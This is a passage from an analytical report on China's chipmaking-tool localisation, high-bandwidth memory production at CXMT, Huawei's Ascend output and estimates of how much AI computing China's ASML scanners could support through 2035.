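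China also gained some of its position in chipmaking tools through an acquisition. In 2016 a Beijing state company bought the American toolmaker Mattson, which leads the world in machines that strip off photoresist with plasma. By 2024 China had tied with Japan for first place in that market, with 35% each, though the whole market was worth only about $300 million.

Inspection is harder to enter. The tool has to find flaws a few nanometres wide among billions of features, distinguish them from harmless variations, and keep up with the production line. A fab can check a new etcher with inspection tools it already trusts, but it needs a better inspection tool to check a new one. If the new tool misses a flaw, the fab may process thousands of bad wafers before anyone notices, a risk few managers would take to save money on one machine. Still, Chinese sales of inspection tools grew by 63% in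 2025 and sales of ion implanters by 86%, both from a low base. Naura recorded its first revenue from implanters that year and became the second-largest Chinese supplier.

Photoresist makers adjust their mixture to the light used and the feature size, and the fab then adjusts its exposure and etching to the mixture, so a fab that changes supplier has to repeat much of this work. A slightly impure batch can also ruin the wafers it touches. Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China’s chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025) names photoresist and silicon wafers as likely bottlenecks because advanced chips require very high quality and purity.

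Chinese suppliers of all these products also need data from advanced fabs, but China has few advanced lines that could provide it. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* identifies the lack of such feedback as the main obstacle for toolmakers at advanced nodes.

The type of input also determines how quickly a cut-off would hurt. A fab can keep using a foreign etcher for as long as it can repair it. It uses up photoresist and blank wafers every day, and photoresist spoils with age, so a stockpile of it can't last for many years. Without foreign design software, a fab could keep making chips that were already designed. The damage would come later, as new designs took longer or contained more errors.

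### What the average hides

Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, as the Economist reported in an article reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The money behind those percentages is more informative:

| Year | Sales by Chinese suppliers ($ billion) | Sales by foreign suppliers ($ billion) | Chinese share |
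|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 22 | 8% |
| 2023 | 5 | 32 | 14% |
| 2025 | 10 | 39 | 21% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 15 | 43 | 26% |
| 2028 (forecast) | 33 | 44 | 43% |

Foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese market fell between 2021 and 2025, but their sales there rose 77%. Chinese fabs were expanding so fast that they bought more from both foreign and domestic suppliers, and they also stockpiled foreign tools for later use. Bernstein doesn't expect these imports to fall before 2028. It forecasts that Chinese suppliers will gain share because their sales will triple from the 2025 level while imports stay roughly flat.

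The forecast deserves some caution. An earlier version of Bernstein's model predicted a Chinese share of 36% in 2026. Chinese toolmakers are now on course to sell more that year than the model predicted, but fabs are importing about twice as much as it predicted. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives figures close to Bernstein's for past years, 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025, but forecasts only 39% by 2030. Bernstein also recommends Naura, AMEC and Piotech to investors.

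Chinese fabs have often replaced American tools with Japanese ones. Bernstein's analysts think the fabs cared more about removing American suppliers than about buying Chinese tools. Tokyo Electron's revenue in China grew by 25% a year between 2018 and 2024, about twice as fast as that of Applied Materials or Lam Research. According to a Nikkei analysis reproduced in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking tools from Japan between 2020 and 2025. Buying Japanese tools protects the fabs from US restrictions only as long as Japan keeps selling to them.

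The average also obscures weak categories that are as necessary as the strong ones. Chinese suppliers have only a few percent of the market for tracks, the photoresist-coating machines that Japan dominates. A scanner is useless without a track, so China could build a perfect scanner and still be unable to equip a new advanced fab.

China had 7% of the world market for deposition tools in 2024, but less than 1% in atomic layer deposition, according to CSET. This method builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, which makes it suitable for the thin, even coatings that self-aligned patterning requires. SMIC probably needs it to make its 7 nm chips.

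### Foreign parts in Chinese tools

A chipmaking tool contains many specialised components. An etcher, for example, needs vacuum pumps, valves, power supplies that create the plasma, instruments that control the flow of gas, and a chuck that holds the wafer. Naura or AMEC can design and assemble the machine but buy some of these parts abroad, and the whole machine still appears as Chinese in statistics on tool sales.

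There is no good public estimate of how much of the value of Chinese tools comes from imported parts, but if it were 30%, the Chinese share of spending in 2026 would drop from 26% to about 18%. A cut-off of those parts could do much more damage than that suggests, because a machine missing even one valve is useless.

Foreign suppliers can still sell many of these components legally. Ball told Congress in November 2025 that export controls often omit them, which allows Chinese companies to rebuild advanced tools themselves. Even some components of EUV machines were legal to sell. Gaps in the controls may therefore have contributed to China's recent progress in tools, and stricter rules could interrupt it.

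Late deliveries of Japanese parts reportedly held back China's immersion scanners in 2026, although nobody had banned the parts. Components also wear out, so a fab with Chinese tools may depend on foreign spares for years after it buys the tools. Such a fab could fail the test of endurance even if Chinese companies made every machine in it.

### State money and buying rules

The Chinese state supports toolmakers by investing in them and putting pressure on their customers. It invests mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The fund's third phase started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). That money has to cover the whole chip industry for several years, yet it is only slightly more than Chinese fabs spent on imported tools in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, the fund is shifting its money towards lithography and design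 software.

The fund has also begun to invest in parts. VietNamNet reports that it put 2 billion yuan into core components for etchers and lithography systems. That is well under 1% of its capital. CNews cites a Taiwanese newspaper's claim that the government is preparing another package of up to 500 billion yuan, which would be larger than the third phase.

The industry ministry also subsidises up to 15% of a fab's purchases of Chinese tools, according to VietNamNet. The chipmaker Nexchip has described subsidies that require a fab's share of local equipment to exceed 50% for chips at 120 nm or older, but only 25% for 40 nm and 28 nm. Bernstein's analysts note that these thresholds seem slightly above the shares fabs already used. The thresholds also reflect how much the government thought Chinese tools could do at each node.

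A stricter rule, which the government has not published, requires half the equipment for new capacity to be Chinese. Reuters' sources said the rule pushes fabs towards Chinese suppliers even where foreign tools are still available. One said it sped up Naura's work on etching because the company had to improve quickly. Naura had only recently put its etchers into use at 14 nm when it began the 7 nm trial at SMIC.

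China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) ranked Naura fifth among the world's toolmakers in 2025, up from eighth in 2022. That rank is doubtful because TechInsights places KLA in the top five, but Naura has clearly become a large company.

Nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Local suppliers sell some tools for about 20% less than foreign ones. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* also attributes the weak margins to price competition. Low margins leave less money for research, so these companies may still need state support as they grow.

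### "Small, fragmented and weak"

Some leaders of China's chip industry think the country has divided its money among too many companies. In a February 2026 article in *Science and Technology Review* proposing a Chinese ASML, they called the industry "small, fragmented and weak". According to TrendForce, they counted more than 180 companies in wafer-making equipment and over 100 developers of design software. They named design software, silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment as the areas where the United States was trying to hold China back.

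The authors claimed Chinese breakthroughs in EUV lasers, wafer stages and optics, but thought it would be harder to combine such components into a working machine. They proposed a trial 7 nm line with only Chinese equipment, which would test this. The line would need a Chinese track, implanter and inspection tool as well as a scanner, and one bad machine could spoil the output of all the others. A successful trial would be much better evidence of independence than another rise in the average share.

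Competition has not yet reduced the number of companies. In November 2026, the head of a Chinese equipment trade association said that dozens of companies were making nearly identical tools for every step (Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*). Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025) offer a more favourable view in *Semiconductors*, explaining that many Chinese analysts think the state deliberately lets many firms compete so that it can weed out the weak ones and build national champions from the rest. This approach worked for electric cars, but it is riskier for advanced chipmaking tools because the few fabs able to test them can't give dozens of suppliers the same attention.

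### Who wants 80% by 2030?

Gerstl's *Self-Sufficient China Aims to Meet 80% of Its Own Chip Needs* traces the target of 80% self-sufficiency by 2030, which news reports often present as China's goal, to a roadmap by 13 chip industry executives. The roadmap has the same 14 nm and 7 nm goals as the journal article, so the two are probably the same proposal or closely related. Gerstl doesn't report that the government has adopted the 80% figure, so it is safer to treat it as an industry proposal than as state policy.

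The 80% target is a self-sufficiency rate for chips, so it doesn't measure where the tools used to make them came from. Gerstl puts the 2024 rate at 33%, while Goldman Sachs put it at 14% by value. China could meet the target by one of these measures and still fall far short by the other.

The state's own plans are less clear. Duchâtel and colleagues listed targets that they expected in the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030:

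- annual production of 600 billion chips, with sales above 2.4 trillion yuan;
- half of the world's capacity for older chips;
- full domestic capability below 22 nm;
- breakthroughs in processes at 7–10 nm and 3–5 nm.

They wrote before the government adopted the plan, so the final text may differ. The first two targets are easy to check but have little to do with AI chips. The last is more relevant, but a "breakthrough" could mean anything from a laboratory sample to mass production.

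### The record of Made in China 2025

The 70% target for 2025 came from an earlier government plan, Made in China 2025. China missed it by every available measure. IC Insights, an American market research firm, had predicted that the country would reach only about 23% (South China Morning Post's *China to fall short of Made in China 2025 localisation target*). Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua professor and deputy chairman of the industry association, used a more generous measure, which put the domestic share at 13% in 2013 and 41.4% in 2022, but even he called 70% nearly unattainable (Tom's Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable*).

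VietNamNet reports that at the start of 2025 Beijing set a goal of raising the domestic share of equipment from 25% to 30% that year, and that the share had reached 35% by year-end. Beating a five-point, one-year target is much less remarkable than meeting a ten-year target, but it does suggest that toolmakers were progressing faster than the government expected.

A missed target may also matter less in China than elsewhere. NBC Connecticut explains that people generally read Chinese targets as a direction rather than a figure to reach by a certain date. The chip industry grew enormously under Made in China 2025 even though it fell far short of its 70% target. Even if China misses the 80% goal, the goal could likewise attract a great deal of investment.

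Duchâtel and colleagues call chips the only one of the plan's ten sectors to miss its targets, but USCC's *Made in China 2025*, a staff report for a US congressional commission, also found mixed results in aviation and new materials. It found that China tended to miss its goals where a few strong foreign companies dominated the market and guarded specialised knowledge. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* found the most progress where production needed a lot of capital, demand was large, or no global leader existed yet. Etching met the first two conditions. Inspection tools, tracks and photoresist all have entrenched American or Japanese leaders, so China's successes in other industries are a poor guide to how quickly it will replace these suppliers.

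## Can China make the memory that AI chips need?

China can make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only in small quantities, and most of what its main producer makes is unusable. Until 2026, China's best AI chips used South Korean memory, which Chinese companies bought before US controls cut off the supply or smuggled in afterwards. For chips that need HBM, memory will probably limit production more than processor wafers will in 2026 and 2027, though the two limits could be close by 2028.

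### Why a processor waits for its memory

Each time a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), the processor has to read the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, from memory. Suppose a model has 80 billion parameters of one byte each and uses all of them for every token. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can read 4 terabytes per second, so it needs 20 milliseconds to read the 80 gigabytes and can write at most 50 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 160 billion. At this precision the 950DT does a thousand trillion operations a second, so it finishes the arithmetic in 0.16 milliseconds and its arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. The 950PR has the same processor dies but a memory bandwidth of only 1.6 terabytes per second, so it could write at most 20 tokens a second.

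Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, because the processor can read the parameters once for all of them. In this example, about 125 simultaneous users would keep the 950DT's arithmetic units busy, while the 950PR would need more than 300. But the processor must also store and reread a separate record of each user's conversation. These records soon take up much of the memory and bandwidth, which limits the benefit of adding users.

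### How a stack is built

HBM consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. It is fast mainly because its connection to the processor is wide. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, a stack of HBM3E has 1,024 data lines that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits per second, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes per second. The generations run from HBM2 through HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E to HBM4, the newest in mass production.

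The fab first makes DRAM dies, which are larger than those for ordinary memory. It etches holes into them, 3 to 5 micrometres wide and up to 100 micrometres deep, and fills the holes with metal to make vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It then grinds the wafer down to a thickness of a few tens of micrometres, cuts out the dies and stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, which routes signals in and out.

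The dies also have to stick together and get rid of their heat. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria 2025) describes two methods. Samsung and Micron press the dies together one at a time with a film between them. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. This is faster and carries heat away better, but thin dies warp more easily. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method. It can't buy the same compound, because SK Hynix has an exclusive agreement with the Japanese supplier.

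One bad layer can ruin a whole HBM stack. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 are functional and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If each layer carries the same risk, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive assembly, and the overall yield would fall to about 21%.

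### CXMT, YMTC and Huawei's own memory

CXMT was early with HBM2 but late with HBM3. The Tom's Hardware article *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a report that the company had begun mass-producing HBM2 in 2024, about two years earlier than expected. Li cites a broker's forecast of HBM3 mass production in the first half of 2026. But in June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip to HBM3E.

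CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers. Reuters reported in October that the company planned to begin limited production within two months (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). Its yield was 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, so CXMT needs roughly three times as many dies as SK Hynix for each good stack. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3.

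People familiar with CXMT say it is three to five years behind SK Hynix and Samsung, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. That seems more realistic than the two-year gap one might infer from the start of SK Hynix and Samsung's HBM3E sales in 2024, because they were producing it in volume. Both companies and Micron have since moved on to HBM4.

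CXMT is much stronger in ordinary DRAM, where it ranks fourth in the world. Wang and colleagues expect it to have nearly as much wafer capacity as Micron by the end of 2026, but to use little of it for HBM:

| End of year | CXMT's total capacity (wafers a month) | Capacity for HBM (wafers a month) | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
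| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

The figures from 2026 onwards are forecasts based on the assumption that the government will press CXMT to make more HBM. The company has good commercial reasons to make ordinary DRAM instead, because a wafer of it holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a higher margin at 2026 prices.

CXMT is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) gives the plant's planned capacity as 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could handle all the HBM wafers in the forecast for the end of 2026. If it is a finished stack, the plant could equip only 7,500 Ascend 950DTs a month, since each chip uses four stacks.

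The flash memory maker YMTC doesn't appear to make HBM. It is testing DRAM on a small line and plans to devote about half of its next fab to DRAM. YMTC also has long experience bonding wafers directly, copper to copper, which could become useful for taller memory stacks. Its former subsidiary XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024, designed for 3,000 wafers a month, but no production has been publicly confirmed.

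Huawei designs its own HBM but has no memory fab, and it doesn't disclose who makes the memory. Its Atlas 350 card uses the 950PR chip. Tom's Hardware lists the card's memory as HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory used in phones. The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the older 910C but half the bandwidth, and in a purported photograph the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

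The 950DT is more demanding. To reach 4 terabytes per second with four stacks, it needs 1 terabyte per second from each, which is close to what the best HBM3E delivers. If CXMT's samples perform like HBM3, they may fall short. A custom connection between processor and memory could make up some of the difference, and Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use one.

### Thirteen million foreign stacks

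The US government announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. SemiAnalysis has described the controls both as covering only memory better than HBM2E and as covering HBM2E as well. Samsung's shipments to China were largely HBM2E, and it hurried to complete them before the deadline, which fits the second description.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks, of which 7 million arrived in the month between the announcement and enforcement. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. At eight stacks per processor, that is enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

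Epoch AI estimates how much of this Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, about 10.4 million. By then Huawei had made roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. These would have used 7.6 million stacks if one package in five failed. The remaining 2.8 million would equip 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Memory smuggled in during 2025 would equip another 150,000.

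Together with domestic memory, this gives Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026:

| Processor | Source of memory | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these processors would use Chinese HBM, and about a third would still depend on foreign HBM. The smuggling figures are the weakest because Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. It calls the result highly speculative. Foreign HBM reaches China by several routes. Wang and colleagues report that intermediaries ship partly assembled products from third countries, and Chinese companies then remove the HBM and put it on their own processors.

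In September 2025, SemiAnalysis predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C processors. Epoch AI expects only about a million Chinese stacks to end up in working Huawei processors, partly because it expects other chip designers to get a quarter of CXMT's output. That would be enough for 240,000 950DTs, which each need half as many stacks as a 910C.

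### Is memory or SMIC the tighter limit?

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both consider HBM the main bottleneck. SemiAnalysis calculated that, with enough HBM, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. It also pointed out that in the 2025 trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography machines, though Chinese negotiators may just have asked for what they thought they could get.

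Prices are better evidence of how scarce HBM is in China. Reuters' sources said that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Huawei and three other designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in 2026 as memory costs made it harder to increase output. CXMT would also have little reason to start production at a 20% yield if its customers could easily get HBM elsewhere.

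Other analysts are more concerned about processors. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued that SMIC's N+3 process works for phone chips but is not viable for data centre chips, because their much larger dies would have low yields. Liang and Li also considered SMIC's capacity the more immediate problem. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* described advanced processors, HBM and packaging as severe constraints but did not rank them.

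HBM would remain a tighter limit than wafers even if yields were low. If China's capacity is only 20,000 advanced wafers a month, near the bottom of the published estimates, and half of it goes to Ascends, a 40% yield would supply dies for 3.4 million Ascend 950s a year. That is about 14 times as many as Chinese HBM can equip in 2026. A 10% yield would supply dies for about 860,000, still more than three times as many as the HBM can equip.

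The 950PR, by contrast, doesn't need HBM. CXMT makes phone memory in large quantities, so a shortage of SMIC wafers or packaging capacity could well be what limits the 950PR's production. That would explain why some reports blame SMIC for Huawei's shortage while others blame memory. Huawei could make more 950PRs and fewer 950DTs, but it would then have plenty of processors for reading prompts and too few for writing answers quickly.

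The main constraint is likely to shift from memory towards processor wafers by 2028. If CXMT's HBM capacity grows as in the table and stacks take five months to reach finished processors, about seven times as many HBM wafers will feed into processors in 2028 as in 2026. Better yields could double the number of good stacks again, making the total increase roughly fourteenfold, at which point 10,000 processor wafers a month would become the limit. Huawei would reach this point sooner if it used more processor silicon per gigabyte of memory. However, SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have far more than 20,000 wafers a month, which would keep memory the tighter limit for longer. Epoch AI assumes memory remains the tighter limit through 2028, but treats its output figures as upper bounds in case processor wafers or packaging run short first.

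### Fine lines without EUV

Chinese memory makers can get further without EUV than SMIC can, because a DRAM die repeats one small cell billions of times. Much of the pattern is long parallel lines, which self-aligned patterning makes well. TechInsights measured lines on CXMT's fourth-generation process that repeat about every 30 nm, slightly finer than the tightest wiring on SMIC's N+3. CXMT says its fifth generation reduces this to 24 nm with quadruple patterning. The scanner then only has to print the first set of lines at 96 nm, which an immersion machine can easily do.

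The connections between layers are harder to make. Each contact has to land on its target without touching the structures beside it, and the room for error shrinks with every generation. Micron nevertheless stayed with DUV until two generations after the one CXMT was making in 2025, then introduced EUV for a single layer. Zakaria concludes that CXMT could follow the same path and probably reach HBM4 but would struggle with its successor, HBM4E.

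Newer HBM also needs a better base die. SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM4 base dies on processor nodes, while Micron used a memory process and got a slower product. CXMT could also use a memory process, or a simpler 12 nm processor node. If it wanted a more advanced base die, it would probably have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

CXMT still needs a lot of immersion scanners. HBM takes more than three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, even before accounting for its low yield, so a shift towards HBM uses more scanner time. CXMT is building or planning three more fabs, which could take it past 600,000 wafers a month. It can't yet equip them with Chinese scanners, and US rules restrict the supply and servicing of tools for memory as fine as CXMT's. China's memory industry would therefore fail the test of expansion for the same reason as SMIC.

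### What the stock-market listing changes

CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) when it listed in Shanghai on 27 July 2026. That was about twice the 29.5 billion yuan it had planned to spend on new production technology and research. The prospectus includes no HBM project, but CXMT could spend the extra money on one.

The boom in memory prices has helped CXMT's finances more than its listing did. According to Tom's Hardware, the company made a net profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice what the listing raised. At the end of 2025, it still had accumulated losses of about 37 billion yuan, after nearly a decade of losses during which the city of Hefei supported it. CXMT can now pay for much of its own expansion, although other investors hold majority stakes in two of its fab companies and are entitled to part of the profit.

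These profits could disappear quickly. Wang and colleagues found that CXMT's average price rose 57% in the first quarter of 2026, while the amount of memory it shipped grew only 11%. Its cost per bit for DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, is over 30% higher than its rivals', so a fall in prices would hurt CXMT first. The money from the listing would help it keep building through a slump.

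More money won't necessarily produce more HBM. MS Hwang of Counterpoint, quoted in Daily Excelsior's *China's memory chipmaker CXMT shares soar in its blockbuster share listing* (2026), considers tool restrictions to be CXMT's main challenge. CXMT also now has private shareholders, who will earn more from ordinary DRAM while prices stay high. But state investors still hold over 30% of the company, and Beijing can press it to make HBM at a lower profit.

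## How many AI chips could China make by 2035?

The scanners China already owns could in principle print tens of millions of H100-equivalents a year, compared with the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. To approach that figure, China would have to stop using the scanners for phone chips, older chips and ordinary memory. Even then, according to the most detailed estimate, it would make about a tenth as much as the United States through 2035. The gap could shrink considerably if China keeps importing scanners as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025.

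### The stock in October 2026

On the podcast ChinaTalk in October 2026, Aqib Zakaria estimated that China had around a million H100-equivalents and the United States more than 30 million. The Chinese figure covers only Chinese-designed chips inside China. Zakaria and a colleague, Nick Corvino, found almost another million that China can use remotely in data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and other parts of Southeast Asia. Including these reduces the American lead from about 30 to 1 to about 15 to 1. Zakaria called everyone's numbers hazy, and the host, Jordan Schneider, took 10 to 1 as the worst case for the United States.

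Neither of the one-million figures includes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought and installed in China. A rough cross-check suggests that these may amount to another million. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025. If that share is thirty million H100-equivalents, the world has about forty million. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts China's share at around 5%, or about two million. The dates of these figures don't quite match, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

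Europe 2031 also measures China's share in gigawatts of electricity. By that measure the share is more than twice as large, at 11.5%, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same amount of computing.

Nick Brown, a co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank, sorts Chinese computing by how much control the United States has over it. The US government could cut off China's access to rented chips at any moment. It loses control of exported chips once the buyer has them, but it can still block further sales. It has very little control over chips that China makes with its own supply chain. This last group matters most for 2035, and today's stock is a poor guide to its size because most chips from 2026 will be obsolete by then. China's annual production capacity is a better measure, and it depends partly on the country's lithography scanners.

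### How many scanners does China have?

Published figures run from about 90 to 600, mainly because they count different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 90 | Immersion scanners that Chinese companies bought from ASML in 2024 |
| 129 | Immersion scanners that ASML sold worldwide in 2024 |
| 343 | ASML immersion scanners that Chinese-owned fabs imported between 2012 and March 2026 |
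| 350 | Advanced scanners in operation in China |
| 374 | DUV scanners of all types that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024 |
| 600 | DUV scanners that ASML wanted to be able to build each year, worldwide, by 2025 or 2026 |

The most useful figure for China's stockpile of immersion DUV scanners is 343, from a study that Brown and Saif Khan, a former White House adviser, published in September 2026. Lianhe Zaobao reports that about 270 of the scanners are NXT:1980i models, 28 are newer and around 45 are older. The first two groups, roughly 298 scanners, are good enough for 7 nm chips. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* points out that ASML never made a scanner called exactly "NXT:1980i", and that the study's shorthand probably covers the original 1980Di and the faster 1980Fi.

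The count leaves out scanners in foreign-owned fabs in China, and it doesn't subtract those that owners have since scrapped or re-exported. It also leaves out Nikon's machines, but this makes little difference because ASML has at least 90% of the immersion market. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that 350 advanced scanners are in operation. That is close to 343, but neither number confirms the other, because Brown and Khan counted imports, including old models, and nobody has published a count of how many of those machines still run.

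Much of the remaining confusion comes from mixing immersion scanners with dry ones. Of the 374 DUV machines that ASML shipped in 2024, 245 were dry. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China bought a majority of those too, so at least 123 dry scanners went to China along with the 90 immersion scanners. Counting all DUV machines would therefore give a 2024 total more than double the number of immersion scanners. Dry scanners can't print the finest layers of an AI chip, so the number of immersion scanners limits output.

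The AI Futures Project's figure of about 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024 fits well with Brown and Khan's much larger total if it refers only to immersion scanners. Brown and Khan have 89 immersion scanners arriving in 2025, which leaves about 74 of their immersion total for the years before 2021 and the first months of 2026.

The figure of 600 DUV tools is ASML's worldwide capacity target, not a number for China. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* (2023) corrected its headline after ASML explained that the claim about China came from a mistranslation.

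Tom's Hardware considers the total of 343 plausible but warns that nobody can reconstruct the yearly figures from ASML's accounts. Those yearly figures imply that China took about 70% of ASML's immersion scanners in both 2024 and 2025. The American Enterprise Institute also estimated about 90 machines for 2024, but it applied a 70% share to ASML's worldwide sales, so its estimate may not be independent evidence. Brown and Khan estimate that China spent over $13 billion on 179 scanners in the two years, or about $73 million each, which is consistent with the usual price of $60–80 million that Brown gives.

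It is less clear whether China is still buying 90 a year. Its share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, then to 19% and 14% in the first two quarters of 2026. ASML said some of the 2024 deliveries filled orders from earlier years. But Brown and Khan still put China's share of immersion shipments at 60–70% in early 2026. China's share of total system sales could have fallen while its immersion share stayed high if ASML was selling more EUV machines to other countries or fewer dry scanners to China.

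### From scanners to computing capacity

Two formulas turn a number of scanners into a quantity of computing:

wafers a year = scanners × wafers an hour × hours in use ÷ exposures per wafer

H100-equivalents a year = wafers a year × chips per wafer × yield × share given to AI × performance per chip

"Wafers an hour" means passes through the machine, so a wafer that needs 36 exposures counts 36 times.

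The scanners China has been buying can process 275 to 330 wafers an hour, according to the American Enterprise Institute. At the lower speed, a scanner running nonstop would make 2.4 million exposures a year. The example below assumes that it runs 80% of the time and makes only dies for Huawei's Ascend 950. As in the earlier examples, each wafer needs 36 immersion exposures and holds 143 dies, of which 40% work. Each Ascend 950 has two dies and is about half as fast as an H100.

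| Step | Input | Result for one scanner in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 275 an hour, 80% of the time | 1.93 million passes |
| Wafers | 36 passes each | 53,500 wafers |
| Working dies | 143 per wafer, 40% yield | 3.1 million dies |
| Processors | Two dies each | 1.5 million processors |
| Computing capacity | 0.5 H100-equivalents each | 770,000 H100-equivalents |

So a single scanner could print the critical layers of as many processors as Huawei is likely to make in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's estimate is of the same order of magnitude. It calculates that the roughly 90 immersion scanners China bought in 2024 could sustain "several million" 7 nm wafers. If that means three million, each scanner could sustain about 33,000.

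The biggest omission is memory. The Ascend 950DT needs four HBM stacks, and China prints the memory dies with the same kind of scanner. Suppose that an HBM die measures 120 mm² and that a memory wafer needs 15 immersion passes. Both numbers are rough assumptions. A wafer then holds about 530 dies, and at CXMT's overall yield of about 25% it produces 16 good eight-layer stacks, enough for four processors. The scanner time for one finished 950DT is:

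- processor dies: 36 passes ÷ 28.6 processors per wafer ≈ 1.3 passes
- memory: 15 passes ÷ 4.1 processors per wafer ≈ 3.7 passes

With about five passes per processor instead of 1.3, the scanner's annual output drops to about 390,000 processors, or 195,000 H100-equivalents. Memory takes up almost three quarters of the scanner's time, mostly because of CXMT's low yield.

Brown and Khan make a more cautious estimate, reported by Lianhe Zaobao, that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-equivalents a year in a fab with enough supporting equipment. Epoch AI's totals for 2026 imply that a 910C is worth about 0.8 H100s, so this comes to at least 80,000 H100-equivalents. The difference from 195,000 is not very surprising, because advertised speeds assume ideal conditions, a real 7 nm process probably uses immersion for more than the dozen most critical layers, and the 910C needs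 eight memory stacks instead of four.

Together, all 298 of the better scanners could support at most about 24 million H100-equivalents a year using Brown and Khan's figure, or 58 million using the more generous one. Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 23 million.

### Which input matters most?

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, with memory included. The last column gives the output at the favourable value divided by the output at the unfavourable one.

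| Input | Unfavourable | Favourable | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scanner time given to AI | 1% | 100% | 100× |
| Number of scanners | 298 | 1,100 | 3.7× |
| Overall HBM yield | 20% | 70% | 2.3× |
| Hours in use | 60% | 90% | 1.5× |
| Computing per unit of processor silicon | As in 2026 | 45% more | 1.5× |
| Processor yield | 23% | 75% | 1.4× |
| Immersion passes per processor wafer | 60 | 36 | 1.2× |
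| Wafers an hour | 275 | 330 | 1.2× |

The figure of 1,100 scanners assumes that China imports 90 a year for nine more years. The 45% gain in density assumes that SMIC moves from N+3 to the N+5 process that Ahmad and Wagner sketched. The processor yields are Goldman Sachs's forecasts for 2026 and 2035. Processor yield has a small effect here because raising it doesn't save the scanner time spent on memory. For a chip without HBM, such as the 950PR, the same improvement in yield would more than triple output.

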